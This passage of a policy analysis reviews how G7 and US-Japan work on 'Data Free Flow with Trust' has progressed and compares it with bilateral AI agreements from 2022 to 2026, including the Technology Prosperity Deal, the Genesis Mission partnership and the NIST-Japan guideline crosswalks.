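Arasasingham and Goodman first asked Japan to get the G7 to agree on a definition of trust that guaranteed basic protections but was flexible enough for different legal systems. They also wanted the G7 to choose which kinds of data DFFT should cover first. The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) met in Japan that April and agreed that trust should be "built and realised through various legal and voluntary frameworks," along with guidelines, standards and technologies. That wording lists ways to create trust but doesn't define it. The OECD's *Fostering cross-border data flows with trust* describes the goal as giving data "the desired oversight and protection" after they cross a border, which leaves open who decides what is desired.

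Privacy regulators came closer to defining "trust". In November 2024 they adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Data Free Flow with Trust* (2024), which the EU's and Germany's data protection authorities sponsored. The assembly has 130 member authorities, according to Linkomies's *International DPAs stress data flows and prepare for AI roles*. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Data Free Flow with Trust position paper* (2025) endorses the resolution's seven essential elements: data protection principles, individual rights, security, rules for passing data on to others, limits on government access, independent oversight, and legal remedies. These elements make "trust" more concrete and put more weight on rights than the G20 did. But they apply only to personal data, and the regulators who agreed on them cannot bind their governments. There is still no agreed standard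 of trust for a manufacturer that worries about losing trade secrets when it uploads machine readings abroad.

The second recommendation, to pursue interoperability instead of identical laws, matched what the G7 was already doing. Progress since then has been slow. Schlegel's *G7 DPAs and GPA further develop 'Data Free Flow with Trust'* reports that in 2024 the G7 privacy authorities compared the EU's certification scheme with Global CBPR. At the end of 2025 the authorities were still promising to look for common features. Japan has moved faster on its own, and its regulator's 2026 strategy is to let businesses choose among recognized destinations, certificates and model contract clauses.

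Third, Arasasingham and Goodman wanted Japan to build on Global CBPR and the OECD declaration. The G7 welcomed the declaration and asked for work to bring in more countries. Global CBPR began issuing certificates on June 2, 2025, according to *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR)*, a page by Japan's economy ministry. By that October, its members were nine APEC economies and Dubai's financial center. The UK, Bermuda, Mauritius and Nigeria are associates, but no EU country has joined.

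Companies have been slower to adopt it than governments. Baker McKenzie reported that only four Japanese companies held a Global CBPR certificate as of January 2026, compared with 114 companies elsewhere. Uncertainty may have discouraged some, since the new certificates did not count as a basis for transfers under Japan's guidelines until December 12, 2025. The US government has continued to support the system under Trump. In March 2026 the State Department and Peru's trade ministry hosted officials from 18 jurisdictions, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum Spring Workshop 2026* (2026).

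The fourth recommendation was to have a single international organization coordinate DFFT, with a permanent secretariat, a body for governments and an advisory body for everyone else. In April 2023 the G7 ministers endorsed an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, and their leaders did the same at Hiroshima in May. In December the ministers of the G7 (2023) called the OECD "well suited" to advance the work. By April 2024 the OECD had an expert community on DFFT supporting its digital policy committee, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *OECD Expert Community*.

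The result closely resembles what Arasasingham and Goodman proposed, but it is weak evidence of their influence because they were largely endorsing their sponsor's plan. They reported in the brief that Japan was already planning the partnership and hoping to place it at an organization such as the OECD.

### Was the OECD the right home?

Hosting the work at the OECD leaves out most of the world's countries, including China and India. Arasasingham and Goodman acknowledged that the OECD lacked the WTO's near-universal membership. They also considered a looser forum of data regulators, modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20. They thought this forum could include more countries but would lack the OECD's institutional capacity. They argued that the host, whichever body was chosen, should consist of like-minded and ambitious members and serve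 as a focal point for discussions elsewhere.

That is a good answer for technical work. The G7's first suggestions for the partnership included a public repository of countries' data-transfer rules, help with compliance in fields such as cross-border payments, and a study of privacy-protecting technologies. An OECD secretariat can do all this without China's consent. The WTO became a less promising place to set rules on data flows once the United States withdrew its support.

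The proposal is weaker on the problem that opens the brief, the division of the digital economy into blocs. Cooperation among like-minded countries does little to bring China's rules closer to theirs. OECD members also disagree among themselves, since they include both the United States and much of the EU. The OECD declaration is open to non-members, and any jurisdiction can apply to join Global CBPR, but newcomers would mostly be accepting rules that others had written.

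This makes it more important to seek advice from governments, businesses, researchers and civil society around the world, as the fifth recommendation proposes. The G7 asked the partnership to include all these groups and to work with other international organizations. Experts from outside the OECD could warn the partnership when a proposal would be too expensive for a poorer country to enforce, but as advisers they would have no vote.

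### DFFT in 2025 and 2026

The OECD says in *Data free flow with trust* that its expert community helps turn DFFT into "practical, evidence-based policy solutions." But the G7 privacy authorities wrote in December 2025 that "further work is needed to achieve DFFT." Tan (2025), in *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, described data governance as still fragmented and advised the G7 to use existing regional agreements because global ones face difficulties.

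DFFT remains official policy in Japan, but it was not among the four priorities of the G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026, which were secure AI, AI adoption, resilient digital infrastructure and children's safety online. Japan's vice-minister for digital policy called DFFT a key concept underlying all four, according to the Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting*. The G7 ministers reaffirmed their commitment to DFFT and also insisted on "preserving governments' ability to address legitimate public policy objectives," in a passage that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada quotes. That wording lets each government judge which restrictions on data it can justify. American unions had asked for similar freedom in IPEF.

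## How do these ideas compare with what the United States and Japan have agreed on AI?

Since 2022 the United States and Japan have agreed to cooperate on AI research, computer chips and the protection of sensitive technology. Very little of this binds either government. The 2022 agreement included a paragraph on data rules, the main subject of Arasasingham's work, but the main technology deal of 2025 did not.

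Searches in late 2026 found nothing by Arasasingham on AI, Japan or technology security after the April 2023 brief, so the comparison below is not Arasasingham's.

| Agreement | Legal force | Money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic "2+2" plan, July 2022 | Pledges of intent | No sum promised | OECD declaration on government access; Global CBPR certificates |
| Biden-Kishida fact sheet, April 2024 | "Political understandings" | $110 million from companies for university AI research | Two comparisons of US and Japanese AI guidelines |
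| Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Expressly not binding | Expressly none | Extension of a 1988 science agreement; the research plan in the next row |
| Genesis Mission partnership, June 2026 | Announced plan | $500 million from each government over five years | Eleven joint research teams |

### July 2022: data rules beside export controls

Two months after the launch of IPEF, the two countries' foreign and economy ministers met in Washington as a new committee, the economic "2+2." The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement of the U.S.-Japan Economic Policy Consultative Committee* (2022) mentions AI once, as an example of a technology with both promise and risks. The ministers' 16-point action plan does not mention it. They promised only to "explore and support" joint research on critical and emerging technologies, so Digital Policy Alert's online tracker, *Artificial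 Intelligence regulation in US-Japan Partnership for Growth and Innovation*, overstates the outcome by listing the meeting as a "commitment to regulate Artificial Intelligence."

The plan's fifth point is very close to what Arasasingham and Goodman recommended more than eight months later. Under it, the governments would tackle barriers to cross-border data flows "while respecting different approaches to data governance." They would also expand Global CBPR and support the OECD's work on government access to data, so both were already joint policy when the April 2023 brief advised Japan to build on them.

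The plan also covers export controls, which require a company to get a license before it sells sensitive goods or technology abroad. The two governments would cooperate on controls for microelectronics and surveillance systems, and try to stop emerging technology from leaking through research. Each country set the binding rules under its own law. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China in October 2022, and Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment in July 2023.

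Export controls and free data flows can conflict. An engineer who emails a chip design to a foreign customer is sending data across a border and also exporting the design, which requires a license if the design is on a control list. The controls can override the USJDTA's promise of free data transfers under its security exception. That promise covers less as governments treat more technologies as security matters.

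### April 2024: companies pay for the research

During Prime Minister Kishida Fumio's state visit in April 2024, the two governments announced two university partnerships in AI worth $110 million. U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *The United States and Japan Announce Two New University-Corporate AI Partnerships* (2024) attributes all the money to private companies: NVIDIA, Amazon, Microsoft, Arm and its owner SoftBank Group, and nine Japanese companies. The embassy did not say how much each would contribute.

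- The University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba would combine AI research with workforce training. Amazon and NVIDIA are their corporate partners.
- Carnegie Mellon University and Keio University would study AI that handles several languages and types of data, AI for robots, AI systems that live and work alongside people, life sciences, and scientific discovery.

The arrangement followed a pattern set in 2023, when IBM, Google and Micron put $210 million into similar partnerships on quantum computing and semiconductors. Ministers announce a program and companies pay for it, so neither legislature has to approve new spending.

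The same visit produced research agreements, according to the White House's *Japan Official Visit with State Dinner to the United States* (2024). The US Department of Energy and Japan's science ministry signed an arrangement on high-performance computing and AI. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and RIKEN, Japan's largest research institute, signed another on AI for science. The governments also promised to support each other's new AI safety institutes, compare their AI guidelines, and label official content so the public can recognize it as authentic.

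Commercial investments announced or welcomed during the visit were far larger than the university partnerships. Microsoft planned to spend $2.9 billion in Japan over two years on AI, cloud computing and data centers, about 26 times the value of the partnerships. Amazon Web Services planned to spend about $15 billion by 2027. Both companies were expanding in Japan even though the USJDTA bars Japan from requiring local servers, which suggests that demand for computing can bring data centers to a country without a localization law.

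### October 2025: the Technology Prosperity Deal

President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and Japan's science minister, Onoda Kimi, signed the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) in Tokyo on October 28, 2025. It creates no legal obligations and doesn't commit either government to spend anything. If one government wants to leave and the two cannot agree on an end date, cooperation ends 180 days after notice. The USJDTA, which is binding, requires only four months' notice.

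On AI, the two governments intend to:

- promote exports of Japanese and American AI, from chips and data centers to models and applications;
- enforce and strengthen existing controls on sensitive technology;
- fund research through bodies such as RIKEN and the US National Science Foundation;
- support "pro-innovation" policies and technical standards;
- harmonize practices under their AI guidelines, where applicable, "to encourage interoperability."

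Arasasingham and Goodman presented harmonization and interoperability as alternatives, but the last item treats one as a step toward the other. That progression is more realistic for voluntary guidelines than for data laws, because an agency can revise a guideline without a legislature's approval.

The deal contains nothing on cross-border data flows, data localization or privacy. It leaves existing agreements unchanged, so the USJDTA still applies. It also omits workplace algorithms and biometric data, two of the three AI subjects in the January 2023 brief. For the third, responsible AI, the nearest equivalent is a promise of a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem."

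The purpose of the safety partnership changed too. In 2024 the two institutes were to work on standards and evaluations for AI safety. Under the 2025 deal, the Japanese institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, share a mission "to promote AI innovation." They still plan to study advanced models and improve how researchers measure them.

### What the deal has produced

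When the governments signed the deal, Donovan, an analyst quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), warned that tangible results could take years because new projects might need full review in both countries. The governments announced funding sooner, on June 4, 2026, when they made Japan the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, Trump's program for using AI to speed up science. They plan to invest $1 billion over five years, half from each side, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. The teams come from 12 American national laboratories and 12 Japanese research institutions, and have access to the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. One early project is to build laboratories where AI and robots run experiments.

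By October 2026 all eleven teams had started, according to *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. On October 2 the governments also extended their 1988 agreement on scientific cooperation indefinitely and revised its intellectual property protections. Donovan's warning may still prove right about scientific results, since the teams are new and most of the money depends on future budgets.

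In the October statement, the two governments also said they want other Indo-Pacific countries to adopt trusted AI and rules favorable to innovation. The United States reaffirmed the $20 million it committed at the 2025 APEC summit, and Japan intends to match it. This offer is closer to what some of the region's developing countries requested in 2022 than IPEF's digital rules were, though $40 million is a small sum for the whole region.

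The other commitment is to "physical SI," which aims to combine American AI models with Japanese robots and industrial data. SI stands for "super intelligence," the statement's term for AI. Suppose a robot maker in Nagoya has ten years of records from its factory machines, and an American company wants to train a model on them. The USJDTA generally protects the transfer, but it does not guarantee that the robot maker's trade secrets are safe. Global CBPR would not help, because it covers only personal data. Arasasingham and Goodman wanted the G7 to decide which kinds of data DFFT should cover first, and industrial data would now be a strong candidate.

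### Two approaches to AI regulation

Japan regulates AI lightly at the national level. Its AI Promotion Act, which passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September, sets no fines for companies. CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* describes the approach as giving maximum support to the use of AI while relying on existing laws, under the slogan of becoming the "world's most AI-friendly country." The voluntary AI Guidelines for Business give more detailed advice. Two ministries published them in April 2024 and revised them in March 2025, according to a policy timeline from CSIS (2025).

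The US federal government also relies mainly on voluntary guidance and existing laws. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Several states have passed binding laws for developers of the most powerful models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out the main duties:

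| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

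Tokyo and Washington have similar national AI policies, but a large Japanese developer offering its models in New York could still face duties under state law that it does not have at home. The Technology Prosperity Deal cannot change this because it is a nonbinding memorandum between national governments. These state laws cover the safety of the most powerful models, not the hiring and firing software that worried American unions.

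### The Hiroshima AI Process

The two governments also work together through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in May 2023, about five weeks after Arasasingham and Goodman's brief appeared. That October the G7 published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations developing the most advanced AI systems. In the code, the G7 asks developers to test for risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, protect the systems from theft, and help users identify AI-generated content. It also asks them to protect personal data and intellectual property, two of the three concerns in DFFT. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for companies to report publicly on how they follow the code.

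The process is soft law. At their second "2+2" meeting in November 2023, the United States and Japan promised to advance it, Digital Policy Alert notes, and in April 2024 they agreed to seek support for it from more governments and companies. As it had with DFFT, Japan started with a broad idea, won G7 endorsement, and then moved on to work at the OECD.

### How the two countries matched their AI guidelines

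The best example of AI interoperability between the two countries is a comparison of their voluntary guidelines. The American guidelines are the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards, and the Japanese ones are the AI Guidelines for Business. NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute compared them in two "crosswalks," tables that show where the documents address the same subjects. The crosswalks are dated April 30 and September 18, 2024 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025).

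NIST's *Crosswalk 1* compares definitions in the American framework and the Japanese guidelines. Some closely match, such as that of a robust system, which both describe as one that maintains its performance under a variety of conditions. Other terms are defined by only one side. The Japanese guidelines do not define privacy or explainability, and the American framework does not define "human-centric," the Japanese principle that AI must not violate human rights.

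NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares what the documents advise on 39 topics, from fairness to supply chains. Japanese officials identified the passages in their guidelines that address each one. The entry on "decommission," or taking an AI system out of use, looks like this in simplified form:

| | US framework | Japanese guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 | Appendix 5, items U-7.i and U-7.ii |
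| Emphasis | Procedures and responsibilities for shutting a system down safely | Information that stakeholders should receive after use ends |

In the earlier hypothetical, an Osaka company makes software that decides which shoppers get discounts, and a Japanese retailer uses it. If the company decided to retire the software, the American framework would have it name someone responsible for the shutdown and check which other systems depend on the program. The Japanese passages come from an appendix for businesses that use AI, so they advise the retailer, which should give its stakeholders the relevant information. This row of the crosswalk has no Japanese advice meant for the developer. The crosswalk helps both companies see what their own procedures lack by pointing them to the other country's text.

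Companies cannot get certified through the crosswalk, and AI has no equivalent of the Global CBPR certificate. A company that follows the Japanese guidelines does not gain official recognition under the American framework, or vice versa. Following the Japanese guidelines would not satisfy New York's law either.

The comparison also leaves out some differences. For 33 of the 39 topics, the entry reads "No differences noted," which, according to a footnote, means no major conceptual differences and "does not imply that no differences are present." Privacy and explainability are both among the 33, although the first crosswalk found no Japanese definition of either. Bias is too, although NIST divides it into three categories and the Japanese guidelines do not categorize it. A company that relied on these entries could therefore wrongly assume that one set of procedures would satisfy both documents.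 Japan has also revised its guidelines since officials made the comparison.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists similar comparisons with guidance from Singapore and South Korea. A company working in several Asian countries could use the American framework as a common reference. But even if Japanese and Korean guidance each loosely match the American framework, that is weak evidence that they agree with each other.

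### Chips, China and data rules

CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* promotes "pluralistic interoperability" in its title and argument, which is close to Arasasingham and Goodman's earlier approach to data laws.

The two governments have given priority to hardware. After the July 2022 meeting, Japan's economy minister, Hagiuda Koichi, called next-generation semiconductors the most important area for cooperation, according to The Japan News' *Japan-U.S. to boost economic cooperation, eying China* (2022). The newspaper described the meeting as an effort to counter China and prepare for a possible emergency in Taiwan. In their statement, the ministers don't mention China or Taiwan, though they criticize "economic coercion" and "non-market policies."

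The amounts of money support the same conclusion. Under a 2025 trade agreement, Japan is to invest $550 billion in the United States. The entire Genesis Mission partnership equals less than 0.2 percent of that sum. The first three projects under the agreement were worth $36 billion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* that Japan's trade minister expects AI and chips to feature heavily in the next round. In November 2026, Nippon.com reported a plan by several governments to make AI supply chains more secure, in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

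Arasasingham and colleagues were also concerned about China, but they wanted the United States and Japan to respond by writing data rules that other countries would choose to join, so that Chinese rules would not become the regional standard. Export controls, by contrast, keep technology away from a rival. The two policies can coexist, but data rules become more useful as more countries adopt them, while controls on chip-making equipment depend mainly on the few countries that produce it. This difference may help explain why Tokyo and Washington made progress on chips while the wider talks on data stalled.

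A government may also keep data within its borders for security reasons. In March 2026, Japan promised to develop a "secure and sovereign cloud platform for government data," according to Mullaney, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. This does not appear to conflict with the USJDTA, whose data rules exempt government data. But as more public services use AI, more of the data that AI systems need may fall outside the agreement.

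Companies still want common rules. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, 130 American and Japanese companies asked for more cooperation on AI, more investment, stronger supply chains and "regulatory harmonization," according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Statement of the 63rd U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (2026). For AI, the two national governments could start by harmonizing their voluntary guidelines. Binding rules would be harder to harmonize because state legislatures are writing many of the American ones.
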